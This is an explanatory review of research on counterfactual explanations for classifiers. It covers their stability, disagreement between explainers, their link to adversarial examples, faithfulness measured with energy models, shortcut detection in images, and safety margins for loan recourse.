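| Explainer | Valid counterfactuals, starting from 0, 3, 4, 5 or 9 | Valid counterfactuals, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 100% | 100% |
| C3LT | 100% | 67% |
| CounteRGAN | 43% at the lowest noise, 36% at the highest | 15% at the lowest noise, 9% at the highest |

REVISE reached the desired class most reliably, but its counterfactuals differed most for a given change in the input. The average distance between them stayed about the same as the noise increased tenfold. If the counterfactuals had responded smoothly to the noise, we would expect that distance to grow roughly in proportion. This points to the search as a source of the differences. Sahatova and colleagues suggest that a perturbed image can send the search along a different gradient path to another valid answer. Repeating the search on an unchanged image would show how much of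 the difference the noise causes.

The two explainers that use a trained network instead of a new search gave more similar counterfactuals. This isn't much of an advantage for CounteRGAN, since most of its counterfactuals were invalid.

Missing data can change an input much more. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026) tested ten explainers on two-layer ReLU networks, using four datasets with 4 to 11 features. They removed one to three values from each input, filled the gaps with estimates, and computed counterfactuals for the completed inputs. Nine of the explainers always returned a valid counterfactual. Wachter and colleagues' gradient search did so only 84.6 per cent of the time on average, which Leofante and colleagues attribute to local minima.

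The researchers then applied each recommended change to the true input, which had not been given to the explainer. With one value missing, the median success rate was 71 per cent for ordinary explainers and 86 per cent for those designed to withstand changes such as retraining. With three missing, the rates fell to 59 and 70 per cent.

A better search would not prevent most of these failures. When two input values were missing, an exact explainer's recommendations worked only about half the time on data about concrete and power plants, even with the best of the three methods for filling in the missing values. The nearest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary, so a small error in the estimated input can invalidate it. This test therefore measures something closer to execution tolerance than to input consistency.

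Larger steps and a wider safety margin made the gradient search's recommendations more likely to work, probably because they moved the counterfactual further past the decision boundary. But on the power plant data, the success rate stayed at about 80 per cent even when the search ignored distance.

These studies use "small" for very different changes, from noise that is hard to see to the loss of three out of four features. Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) add in *CEL* that studies of counterfactuals often use different models, measures and ways of splitting the data, which makes their results hard to compare.

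### Different answers for the same input

The explanation can change even when the input stays the same. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (Brughmans, Melis and Martens, 2024) compared ten counterfactual explainers on 40 tabular datasets, with 200 inputs from each. It used them to explain the predictions of a neural network and of a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

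In one example, a model predicted that a 26-year-old woman earned less than $50,000 a year. DiCE changed her age to 50 and increased her capital gains, while a version of NICE, another explainer, changed only her capital gains. A third explainer changed several features, including her sex, age, marital status and education, and a fourth found no counterfactual.

For the neural networks, on average, 63 per cent of the features appeared in at least one explainer's recommended change, and 99.6 per cent were absent from at least one. Someone who wanted to hide the role of a sensitive feature could therefore nearly always find an explanation that left it out. The 99.6 per cent figure is high partly because each explanation changes few features. One version of NICE changed only 14 per cent of the features on average, so it alone left out 86 per cent.

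Some of the disagreement arises because some explainers are designed to produce realistic counterfactuals and others close ones. But explainers with similar goals can also differ. DiCE is designed to stay close to the input, yet two-thirds of the features it changed were left unchanged by the version of NICE designed for closeness. The results were very similar for neural networks and random forests.

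Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, separated the effect of the search from that of the explainer's aim by changing only the random seed. They used random forests rather than neural networks, and a version of DiCE that replaces features with values from other people's records. It tries changing one feature, then two, and so on until the class changes. On census income data, they ran the search with 50 seeds and separately trained the model with 50 seeds. The number of changed features, averaged over 500 people, varied more with the search seed than with the model seed.

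They also repeated every run without allowing changes to sensitive features. In 25 of the 100 comparisons, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. This could not happen if both searches always found the smallest possible set of changes, because the unrestricted search can also reach every counterfactual available to the restricted one.

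## When a counterfactual is also an adversarial example

An explainer that always found the nearest counterfactual would no longer depend on seeds and starting points, but its explanations could still be useless. For an image classifier, the nearest counterfactual is often a picture that looks identical to the original. Security researchers would call such a picture an adversarial example, an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong.

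In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a postal service that reads handwritten digits by machine and pays the sender €5 for every misdelivered letter. A fraudster could collect the money by adding a few dots around a 0 so that the machine reads it as a 5.

### The same search problem

To find an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the smallest change that leads to a different class:

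minimise d(x, x') over all x', subject to h(x') = some class other than h(x)

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the same optimization problem defines both a nearest counterfactual and an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues had already called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

The same search returns sensible advice about a loan but an invisible change to a photograph, partly because the photograph has many more features. Suppose a classifier takes grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and gives every pixel a weight of 1 or −1. Changing every pixel by one grey level out of 255, in whichever direction helps, moves the score by about 39, and nobody would notice. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves the score by only 1. The loan rule has two features, so a change can't be spread thinly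 enough to escape notice.

### What separates the two

Wachter and colleagues named two differences between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. Attackers favour distance measures that allow small changes to many features, and the altered images don't come from the space of real images, so they are not "possible worlds". Browne and Swift reject both. Other researchers had shown that changing one pixel can make a network misclassify most images. Such a change is sparse and visible, but it explains nothing. Adversarial images still fool networks after being printed and photographed, so they can exist in the real world.

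Browne and Swift argue that an explanation has to change features that mean something to the person receiving it. People know what income is and can judge whether it should count, but they can't learn why a network labelled a picture "building" from the redness of one pixel. Browne and Swift would prefer explanations in terms of a network's hidden neurons. In their invented example, the label would have been "car" if a neuron that responds to hubcaps had an activation of 0.87 instead of 0.32. But researchers can interpret only some neurons, and one they examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

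Freiesleben objects that people do understand some counterfactuals made of pixels. For example, one of Van Looveren and Klaise's digit images suggests that the classifier tells a 6 from a 5 by a line at the lower left, which is meaningful even though its individual pixels are not. Attacks can also use meaningful features. In another of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has, which the bank is unlikely to check.

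For Freiesleben, the main difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. A classifier that always gives the true label still has counterfactuals, because a 3 can be changed into a similar-looking 9, but it has no adversarial examples. Freiesleben adds that, less importantly, a counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Attackers may even prefer examples well past the decision boundary, because these are more likely to fool other models too.

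A classifier that labels a 3 as a 9 after an invisible change has misclassified it, but the same label is correct if the 3 has been redrawn to look like a 9. Misclassification therefore separates the two cases, which is hard to do using Browne and Swift's account because both are lists of pixel changes. But the search problem doesn't include the true label, so a person has to look at the result and judge it. With a loan application, a person may have no way to do that. Browne and Swift note that when an institution uses a classifier to make decisions, there is no independent truth for its output to match. A lender could call an approval wrong if the borrower would default, but it can't observe whether a hypothetical applicant would.

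The classifier labels the altered 3 as a 9, and if no closer image gets that label, the altered 3 is the nearest counterfactual. An engineer learns from it that the decision boundary passes extremely close to an ordinary 3, but someone who wants to know why the original picture counts as a 3 and not a 9 learns almost nothing. Freiesleben allows for this by distinguishing a counterfactual, which is a point in the input space, from a counterfactual explanation, which presents that point in a way a person can understand.

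Researchers disagree about why adversarial examples exist, and the answer affects how much the altered 3 reveals about what the network learned. One view that Freiesleben reviews is that adversarial examples lie where training data are scarce, so the network is extrapolating when it labels them. Another view is that networks rely on patterns that predict the class well but that people don't use. If the second view is right, the invisible change reveals a real pattern that the network learned from its data.

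### How similar the algorithms' answers are

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the two kinds of method directly. One pair consists of Wachter and colleagues' gradient search and DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps straight towards the boundary. For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b with the boundary at 0, DeepFool changes the input by

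−f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

The gradient search minimises (f(x') − s)² + μ‖x' − x‖², where s is the target score and μ is a weight on the distance. Its solution changes the input by

(s − f(x)) · w / (‖w‖² + μ)

If s = 0, DeepFool and the gradient search change the input in the same direction, and the two changes become equal as μ shrinks to zero. In the loan rule f = 2a + b − 4, w = (2, 1) and the applicant at (1, 1) scores −1. DeepFool moves the applicant to (1.4, 1.2), the nearest counterfactual by Euclidean distance. The gradient search reaches (1.33, 1.17) with μ = 1 and (1.39, 1.20) with μ = 0.1.

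Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the distance between the two results:

‖ (I − wwᵀ/(μ + ‖w‖²)) · (s − f(x))/μ + I · f(x)/‖w‖² ‖ · ‖w‖

Here I is the identity matrix. For the loan applicant, this bound is very loose.

| μ | Actual distance between the two results | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.075 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.009 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.0009 | 223 |

The bound grows as the two answers converge because it allows for movement at right angles to w, although neither method moves the input that way. No result in the experiments on real data exceeded its bound, but with bounds this loose, that is weak evidence of similarity. The exact formulas are more informative and also cover a second attack, by Carlini and Wagner, which moves a linear classifier's input by c·w for some weight c. This attack's result matches that of the gradient search when μ approaches zero and c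 = (s − f(x))/‖w‖².

The other pair, the counterfactual method C-CHVAE and the attack NAE, searches a latent space for the smallest change that makes the decoded input switch class. If both methods use the same encoder and decoder and may change every feature, they solve the same problem, but their random searches may stop at different points. If those points are at latent distances r₁ and r₂ from the input, and the decoder has Lipschitz constant L, the decoded results are at most L(r₁ + r₂) apart.

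For the experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues used records of defendants released on bail (COMPAS), census income data and German credit data. They measured whether two methods ranked the features in the same order by how much they changed them. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means unrelated orders. These are the averages for neural networks on two of the datasets:

| Attack | Gradient search, bail | Gradient search, income | C-CHVAE, bail | C-CHVAE, income |
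|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Each counterfactual method therefore resembled attacks of its own type more than those of the other type. The near-perfect match between C-CHVAE and NAE is unsurprising because Pawelczyk and colleagues gave both the same autoencoder. Rank correlation does not measure the size of the change, so it would be 1 even if one method moved the input ten times as far as the other.

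Whether a counterfactual and an adversarial example coincide also depends on the choice of distance. Pawelczyk and colleagues used Euclidean distance throughout, which removes one of the differences Wachter and colleagues named between the two. If distance were instead the sum of absolute changes, the loan applicant's nearest counterfactual would be (1.5, 1), while DeepFool would still return (1.4, 1.2).

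The results don't settle the dispute about definitions. Pawelczyk and colleagues counted an attack's output as an adversarial example if its class changed, without applying Freiesleben's criterion that the new class must be wrong. The experiments could give some support to Browne and Swift's view, because attacks on features such as income and age produced much the same changes as an explainer.

### Counterfactuals without support in the training data

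An input's new class can be suspect even when the input has visibly changed. In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing the decision boundary.

Suppose a lender's classifier approves incomes of 1 or more and, through an accident of training, incomes from 0.2 to 0.25, where there were no training examples. For an applicant at 0.6, the nearest counterfactual is 0.25. This counterfactual is unjustified because any path from it to the approved training examples passes through incomes that the classifier refuses. The accidental approval range also makes the explanations inconsistent, since an applicant at 0.62 gets the counterfactual 0.25 while one at 0.63 gets 1.

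Laugel and colleagues' test for such pockets has four steps:

1. Find the closest correctly classified training example in another class, and draw a ball around x that just reaches it.
2. Sample many random points in the ball and keep those that the classifier puts in that class.
3. Link points that are less than a small distance apart. Every point that a chain of links connects to the training example is justified.
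4. Widen the search to the next closest training example, and continue until each remaining group connects to one or stops growing.

This only approximates the definition because a chain can jump across a thin strip of the wrong class and sparse sampling can miss a small pocket.

They then ran three explainers on the high-risk inputs, for which at least a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified. The last column gives the range across the three explainers.

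| Data | Classifier | Inputs with an unjustified counterfactual nearby | Explainers' counterfactuals that were unjustified (high-risk inputs only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | Random forest | 41% | 30–37% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | Random forest | 37% | 17–33% |
| Boston housing | Random forest | 63% | 0–16% |
| Boston housing | Support vector machine | 29% | 0–7% |
| Recidivism | Random forest | 81% | 2–6% |

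The figures in the third column look worse than they are, because an input is counted if even one of its sampled counterfactuals is unjustified. On the housing and recidivism data, the explainers also did better than choosing at random from the sampled counterfactuals. LORE, which tries to change few features, had the lowest or joint lowest share of unjustified counterfactuals in every row.

None of these classifiers was a neural network, and the shares may be quite different for networks because the type of model matters. Logistic regression, for example, has no unjustified counterfactuals, because its target region is a single connected half of the input space.

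An unjustified counterfactual is accurate about the model. The lender's classifier would approve an income of 0.25, and that is useful for an auditor to know. But the training data doesn't support the approval, though there may be no nearby examples that contradict it either. The counterfactual misleads an applicant who takes it as evidence of a general rule, because the classifier refuses an income of 0.3, and retraining could easily remove the small region of approvals around 0.25.

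A connecting path does not rule out an adversarial example either. Laugel and colleagues mention ongoing experiments suggesting that adversarial examples are justified in their sense. The altered 3 could lie in a long, thin part of the target region that extends to real 9s. The test finds isolated pockets, but it can miss places where a connected region comes too close to an ordinary image of another class.

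### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label slightly altered inputs correctly. If this works, an invisible change no longer switches the class, so the nearest counterfactual requires a larger change to the input.

*Counterfactual Training* reviews earlier research that supports this idea. Counterfactuals tend to be more meaningful when the classifier resists adversarial examples, and plausible ones are almost trivial to produce for ensembles of adversarially trained networks.

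*Counterfactual Training*, from January 2026, describes a method that runs counterfactual searches while the network trains. Once a search reaches a set probability of the desired class, training raises the network's score for that class on real examples and lowers it on the counterfactual. This discourages the network from assigning implausible inputs to the class. The method also takes a point from earlier in the search, before any feature has changed by more than a small limit, and uses it as an adversarial example with the original label. It distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals by the size of the change, rather than by misclassification, which is Freiesleben's criterion.

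The paper compares this method with ordinary training on nine datasets. Implausibility, measured as the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the desired class, fell by about 16 per cent on average. It fell by 59 per cent for artificial data arranged in circles, about 10 per cent for three of the four real tabular datasets and 6 per cent for handwritten digits, while two datasets showed no significant change. The networks also became more resistant to attack. These gains come from the whole training method, so they don't show how much adversarial training contributes by itself. Nor does a smaller distance to real data prove that people find the explanations more meaningful.

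Plausible counterfactuals can also lie farther from the original input. When the search could not change certain features, this distance fell by 18 per cent on average across the datasets, but it rose by 35 per cent for digits. *Counterfactual Training* attributes the increase to the ordinary network's vulnerability to adversarial changes, which switched its class despite being much smaller than plausible ones. A greater distance also loosens the limit on how far the nearest counterfactual can move between similar inputs, so a classifier with more plausible counterfactuals won't necessarily have more consistent ones.

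*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2023) leaves the classifier unchanged and passes the attack through a diffusion model, which filters out unrealistic fine-grained noise. This works whether or not the classifier is robust to attacks, but the resulting image depends on the diffusion model as well as the classifier.

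## Whether a realistic counterfactual shows what the classifier learned

A generative model can make a counterfactual look real, but the realism comes from the generator's training data. An explainer can even produce convincing images without using the classifier. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) does this for medical images. Its method compares two sets of images, such as brain scans with and without tumours, and learns which features they share and which belong to only one. It then gives an image from one set the features specific to the other. A separately trained classifier put 91 per cent of the altered brain scans and 98 per cent of the altered blood cell images in the intended class.

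These images would be the same for any classifier. He and Gori present this as an advantage, because a classifier's biases can't distort the result. That makes sense for studying what tumours look like, but someone who wants to know what a particular classifier learned finds out only that it accepts the image. Most explainers do use the classifier to produce counterfactuals, so the results mix what it learned with what the generator learned.

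### A classifier that looks at the background

Suppose a classifier must decide whether a small square in a picture is bright. In the training pictures, bright squares nearly always appear on bright backgrounds, and the background covers far more pixels, so the network relies mostly on the background. Such shortcuts are common. Delzer and Bender (2026) cite two examples in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*: a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag and one that detected pneumonia from markings that differed between hospitals.

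Let s be the brightness of the square and b the brightness of the background, both between 0 and 1. The classifier computes the score s + 4b and outputs "bright" if it is at least 2.5 and "dark" otherwise. A picture with s = 0.2 and b = 0.45 has a score of 2.0, so the output is "dark". The table shows four pictures that an explainer might return.

| Change to the picture | New score | What is wrong with it |
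|---|---|---|
| Square raised to 0.6 | 2.4 | It isn't valid |
| Background raised to 0.6, square moved to a corner | 2.6 | The move has no effect on the score |
| Square raised to 0.8 | 2.6 | It hides the classifier's reliance on the background |
| Background raised to 0.6 | 2.6 | Nothing |

An engineer can catch an invalid counterfactual by running the classifier again, and can find irrelevant changes by undoing each one and checking whether the class stays the same. A hidden flaw is harder to catch, because a brighter square would change this decision, and a viewer who expects the classifier to look at the square sees nothing wrong. A generator trained on these pictures would probably brighten both the square and the background, since the two go together in the data. The result would be valid and typical, but it wouldn't show which change mattered more.

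Some explainers are designed to remove evidence of shortcuts. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) criticises ACE, which filters an attack through a diffusion model, for putting dark patches on some women's chins when it made their faces look old. Beards are correlated with age among the men in the photographs, and the paper's own method avoids such cues. Its faces look better, but if the classifier had learned to treat a beard as a sign of age, the patches were the most informative part of ACE's images.

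To keep the explanations faithful, Jiang and colleagues train LAPACE's generator on the classifier's decisions instead of the true labels. This addresses part of the problem, and it helps most when the decisions and the labels often differ. If the square and the background agree in 98 per cent of the pictures, a classifier that uses only the background gives the true label 98 per cent of the time, so the generator's training data is almost the same either way.

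In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) take the direction of the change from the classifier itself, but use a trained decoder to produce the images. A network's last layer separates two classes with a flat boundary in the space of its internal features. Their method moves an image's features straight across that boundary to their mirror reflection, the same distance on the other side, and the decoder turns each point on the way into an image. When they trained the decoder to keep its output close to the original image, it learned to add invisible noise that changed the class, so they trained it instead to preserve the ratios between distances in the feature space.

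### Comparing a counterfactual with the classifier's own samples

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show why validity can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. They trained a digit classifier with an accuracy above 90 per cent and used three explainers to turn the same 9 into a 7. The classifier was highly confident that all three results were 7s. Wachter and colleagues' gradient search produced an image almost indistinguishable from the original 9, another explainer produced one that looked like an adversarial example, and REVISE, which searches a latent space, produced one that looked much more like a real 7.

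They therefore define plausible and faithful counterfactuals by the distributions they come from:

plausible: x' ~ p(x | y')

faithful: x' ~ p_θ(x | y')

Here y' is the desired class, p is the distribution of real inputs in that class, and p_θ is the distribution that the classifier, with weights θ, has learned for it. An ordinary classifier doesn't generate inputs, but we can use its scores to define such a distribution. The energy E(x) of an input is minus the classifier's raw score for the desired class, and inputs with lower energy count as more likely:

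p_θ(x | y') ∝ e^(−E(x))

To draw a sample, Altmeyer and colleagues start from a random input and repeatedly take a small step towards lower energy, adding some random noise rⱼ each time:

xⱼ₊₁ = xⱼ − (ε²/2) · ∇E(xⱼ) + ε · rⱼ

A counterfactual's *unfaithfulness* is its average distance from many such samples. Its *implausibility* is its average distance from real examples of the desired class.

For the picture classifier, the score for "bright" is s + 4b. Samples from the resulting distribution have an average background brightness of 0.77 and an average square brightness of 0.58. Each would average 0.5 if the score did not depend on it. The samples show that the background matters more to the classifier, and producing them requires no generator trained on real pictures.

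However, adding the same function of the input to every class score can change the distribution without changing any decision. Suppose the network scores "dark" at a constant 2.5. Subtracting 3s from both scores leaves every decision and predicted probability the same, but lowers the average square brightness in the samples from 0.58 to 0.34. Ordinary training depends only on the differences between class scores, so it doesn't determine this shared term. The training of *joint energy models* helps determine it by also lowering the energy of real inputs and raising that of generated ones.

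### How ECCCo searches for faithful counterfactuals

Altmeyer and colleagues' explainer, ECCCo, adds two penalties to the usual gradient search:

loss(x', y') + λ₁ · cost(x, x') + λ₂ · E(x') + λ₃ · Ω(x')

The energy term E(x') pulls the counterfactual towards inputs that the classifier considers typical of the desired class. The last term, Ω(x'), penalises ambiguous inputs. It uses conformal prediction, a way to turn a classifier's scores into a set of reasonable labels. The procedure is as follows:

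1. Run the classifier on labelled examples that it didn't see in training, and record how badly each true label fits its scores.
2. Choose a threshold that most of these values fall below, for example 90 per cent of them.
3. For a candidate counterfactual, collect every label whose misfit is below the threshold.
4. Set Ω to a smoothed count of the labels beyond the first. An image that could be a 3 or a 5 gets a penalty of about 1, and a clear 5 gets none.
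5. Start from x and follow the gradient of the whole objective.

Lowering the energy is enough, so the search itself draws no samples from the classifier's distribution. A variant called ECCCo+ searches only along the main directions in which the data vary.

The table gives results on California housing data for an ordinary ensemble of networks and an ensemble of joint energy models. Lower is better.

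| Explainer | Unfaithfulness, ordinary | Implausibility, ordinary | Unfaithfulness, joint energy | Implausibility, joint energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 4.04 | 1.13 | 1.71 | 0.99 |
| REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| ECCCo+ | 3.88 | 1.20 | 1.28 | 0.60 |

On the ordinary networks, REVISE halved the implausibility of gradient search but made the counterfactuals only slightly more faithful. ECCCo made them 9 per cent more faithful and 72 per cent less plausible. On the joint energy models, REVISE and both versions of ECCCo improved on gradient search in both respects, so a counterfactual can be realistic and faithful if the classifier has learned what real inputs look like. (The unfaithfulness figures aren't strictly comparable between the two kinds of model, because each generates its own samples.)

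ECCCo has a built-in advantage on this measure because it minimises the same energy that defines the samples. Removing the energy term raised its unfaithfulness on the ordinary networks to 4.03, about the same as for gradient search, while removing the ambiguity penalty raised it only to 3.70. The gain in faithfulness was also very small for a simple network that classifies handwritten digits, where unfaithfulness fell from 0.247 to 0.243 while implausibility rose from 0.344 to 0.420.

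ECCCo needs access to the classifier's gradients, and its counterfactuals usually lie farther from the input than those from plain gradient search. It can also push the energy too low.

### Implausible but informative

A faithful counterfactual for a poor model may be useless to an applicant. If the classifier has learned a strange profile of a creditworthy person, ECCCo will recommend changes that match that profile. Altmeyer and colleagues nevertheless argue that a counterfactual should be only as plausible as the model permits. ECCCo's counterfactuals for the ordinary ensemble were implausible, but they appeared to reflect what the networks had learned. A realistic counterfactual from REVISE would have given the impression that the networks had learned the data well.

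This is a good reply for an engineer deciding whether to trust a model, though the engineer must first rule out that an overshooting search or an unsuitable distance measure caused the strange result. It doesn't help the applicant, who still needs sensible advice. An implausible counterfactual also doesn't prove that the classifier makes bad decisions on real inputs, since the digit classifier was right more than 90 per cent of the time.

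### Changing the classifier instead

Another response is to train the classifier so that its faithful counterfactuals are also plausible. This is the aim of *Counterfactual Training*, which adds three terms to the usual training objective:

classification loss + λ₁ · [E(x⁺) − E(x'₁)] + λ₂ · adversarial loss(x'₂) + λ₃ · [E(x⁺)² + E(x'₁)²]

Here x⁺ is a real example of the desired class, x'₁ is a finished counterfactual from a search run during training, and x'₂ is the early point in that search used as an adversarial example. The λ₁ term trains the network to tell real examples from counterfactuals, and its two parts balance out as the counterfactuals come to resemble real examples. Without the λ₃ term, training could keep reducing the objective by making the energies ever larger.

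The paper measures the average distance from counterfactuals to real examples. It also measures the mismatch between the two sets as a whole, which is zero only if their distributions match. The table shows how much this mismatch fell, and how often the search found a valid counterfactual with each kind of training.

| Dataset | Fall in mismatch | Valid, ordinary training | Valid, counterfactual training |
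|---|---|---|---|
| Separate clusters (artificial) | 51% | 100% | 100% |
| Overlapping clusters (artificial) | No significant change | 98% | 86% |
| Circles (artificial) | 94% | 51% | 100% |
| Half-moons (artificial) | No significant change | 100% | 100% |
| Census income | 34% | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | 50% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 25% | 100% | 94% |
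| Handwritten digits | No significant change | 100% | 100% |

The mismatch figures cover only valid counterfactuals, so some of the improvement may come from excluding difficult cases on the census and credit card data, where the search failed for about three in ten inputs after counterfactual training. The paper responds that the training removes implausible solutions that require only small input changes, and that longer searches would find more valid counterfactuals. Accuracy on unaltered test data stayed about the same except on Give Me Some Credit, where it fell substantially.

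The training also worked better with some explainers than with others. ECCCo without its ambiguity penalty generally gave the best results. REVISE gave smaller improvements and was more likely to make the counterfactuals less plausible, probably because its autoencoder already makes them look real, so they reveal little about what training should correct in the classifier.

### Testing image explainers on known shortcuts

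For images, researchers can build a classifier with a known flaw and check whether an explainer exposes it. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, did this with pictures of squares like those above, and with tissue samples in which all the malignant training images came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another. They argue that a low-quality image that reveals the features the classifier uses is worth more than a high-quality one that doesn't.

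The researchers compared three explainers that use diffusion models, ACE, DiME and FastDiME, with their own, SCE. SCE also uses a diffusion model, but it searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier and forces successive counterfactuals to differ. They measured how often each explainer changed the feature that dominated the classifier's decisions, relative to how often that feature dominated. A score near 100 means the two rates nearly match.

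They also tested whether the counterfactuals could help repair the classifier. A simulated user who knew the correct answers looked for counterfactuals that changed only the shortcut, such as a picture with a brighter background and the same dark square. They added these to the training data with the original label, "dark" in this example, and retrained the classifier. The last column in each group shows the share of errors that retraining removed, measured on test images without the misleading correlation.

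| Explainer | Squares: valid | Squares: dominant feature | Squares: errors removed | Tissue: valid | Tissue: dominant feature | Tissue: errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3% | 37 | 0% | 57% | 13 | 7% |
| DiME | 32% | 0 | 9% | 93% | 2 | −4% |
| FastDiME | 24% | 7 | −3% | 78% | 65 | 16% |
| SCE | 100% | 104 | 93% | 53% | 65 | 22% |

A counterfactual method can have high validity and still reveal little about what the classifier learned. DiME changed the classifier's decision for 93 per cent of tissue images but almost never changed the dominant feature, and the classifier made slightly more errors after the repair than before.

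Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, repeated the squares test with four random seeds and got very different results for two of the explainers. DiME now removed 69 per cent of the errors and FastDiME 66 per cent, while SCE removed 91 per cent. But DiME changed the decisions of both the classifier and an independently trained copy for only 8 per cent of the pictures. Bender, Kunz and colleagues note that a few reasonable counterfactuals may be enough to repair a classifier on a simple dataset. So a successful repair doesn't mean that a typical counterfactual exposes the shortcut.

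The 2026 paper also introduces DiDAE, which describes an image by its position along many separate directions, ideally one per concept. It moves the image along one direction at a time and uses a diffusion model to draw the result. On photographs of faces, the classifier had to recognise blond hair but had also learned to use sex as a cue. DiDAE changed either the hair or the sex, and this switched the decisions of both the classifier and its independent copy for only 59 per cent of the faces, because the unchanged cue often still supported the original decision. SCE switched both decisions for 97 per cent, but often by adding masks and textures that don't belong on a face. The independent copy didn't filter these out, since a pattern that fools one network can also fool another trained on the same data. DiDAE's counterfactuals removed 36 per cent of the errors, compared with 23 per cent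 for SCE in a single run.

Engineers who suspect that a classifier relies on a particular feature as a shortcut can change that feature and see whether the prediction changes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) does this for a classifier that detects fluid around the lungs, trained on data in which the diagnosis is correlated with the view from which the X-ray was taken. Test accuracy doesn't reveal such a shortcut if the test images have the same bias. With the strongest bias, changing the view altered 59 per cent of predictions. Adding counterfactual X-rays to the training data reduced this to 12 per cent.

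DiDAE can also search for shortcuts that nobody has named. It ranks its directions by how often moving along them changes the real classifier's decision, and it checks that the finished image has moved in the intended direction. Bender and colleagues first tested this on a classifier that separates fireboats from lifeboats, after selecting its training images so that a jet of water revealed the class. DiDAE ranked the water jet first among 6,144 directions. The final check mattered because another direction appeared to change 309 decisions before the images were generated, but only 4 of those changes passed the check. The test favoured DiDAE because the researchers had used the same water-jet direction to select the training images.

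They then examined a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, trained on unaltered photographs. DiDAE ranked railway tracks and graffiti behind a direction that changes the body of the car. Earlier research had linked graffiti to freight cars, but the tracks were a new finding. Some of the counterfactuals showed an empty track with no car, and the classifier labelled these freight cars. In many of the track images, however, the whole scene changed, not just the tracks. The shortcut also caused few mistakes on real photographs, with one error among the 28 freight cars with tracks and one among the 17 passenger cars. Retraining on the counterfactuals raised average accuracy across the groups from 96.4 to 97.2 per cent.

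## Whether a counterfactual survives small errors and retraining

Even when a counterfactual describes the classifier accurately, an applicant who acts on it can still be rejected if they fall slightly short of it or the lender retrains the model before they reapply. A safety margin usually helps with both problems, and for a linear classifier we can calculate how large it needs to be.

### How much margin an applicant needs

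Suppose a lender approves anyone whose score f(x) = w·x − b is at least 0, and the counterfactual x' lies a distance m past the boundary. Its score is then m‖w‖. The applicant actually reaches x' + ε, where the errors in the separate features are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. These errors change the score by w·ε, which is normal with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The lender refuses the applicant if w·ε is below −m‖w‖. Dividing both sides by σ‖w‖ turns this into the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −m/σ:

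invalidation rate = Φ(−m/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Datta and colleagues, 2022) proves an equivalent formula for logistic regression, which has a straight boundary. The formula doesn't depend on the number of features, because only the part of the error perpendicular to the boundary changes the score.

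The table applies the formula to the loan applicant at (1, 1), for errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Distance past the boundary | Invalidation rate | Cost by the shortest route | Cost if only income changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| σ | 16% | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| 1.645σ | 5% | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 2.33σ | 1% | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 3.09σ | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.85 |

The first extra 0.1 of distance cuts the failure rate by 34 percentage points. Reducing the rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes almost as much additional distance, for a gain of less than one point. The rate never reaches zero, because normal errors have no upper limit. An explainer that searches for a target score can add this margin by raising the target. For a failure rate of 5 per cent under the loan rule, the target would be 4.37 instead of 4.

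### Random errors around a network's boundary

A neural network's decision boundary is curved, so the formula no longer holds exactly. Pawelczyk and colleagues' method, PROBE, treats the network as linear near the counterfactual and estimates the margin m as f(x')/‖∇f(x')‖, the raw output divided by the size of its gradient. It adds a penalty to the usual gradient search whenever the estimated invalidation rate exceeds the user's target.

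The linear estimate can be poor near a corner of the decision boundary. For example, suppose a lender approves people only if income and savings both reach 1, and a counterfactual lies at (1.1, 1.11). The score there depends only on income, so with σ = 0.1 the estimated invalidation rate is 16 per cent. The true rate is 27 per cent, because the applicant can also fall short on savings.

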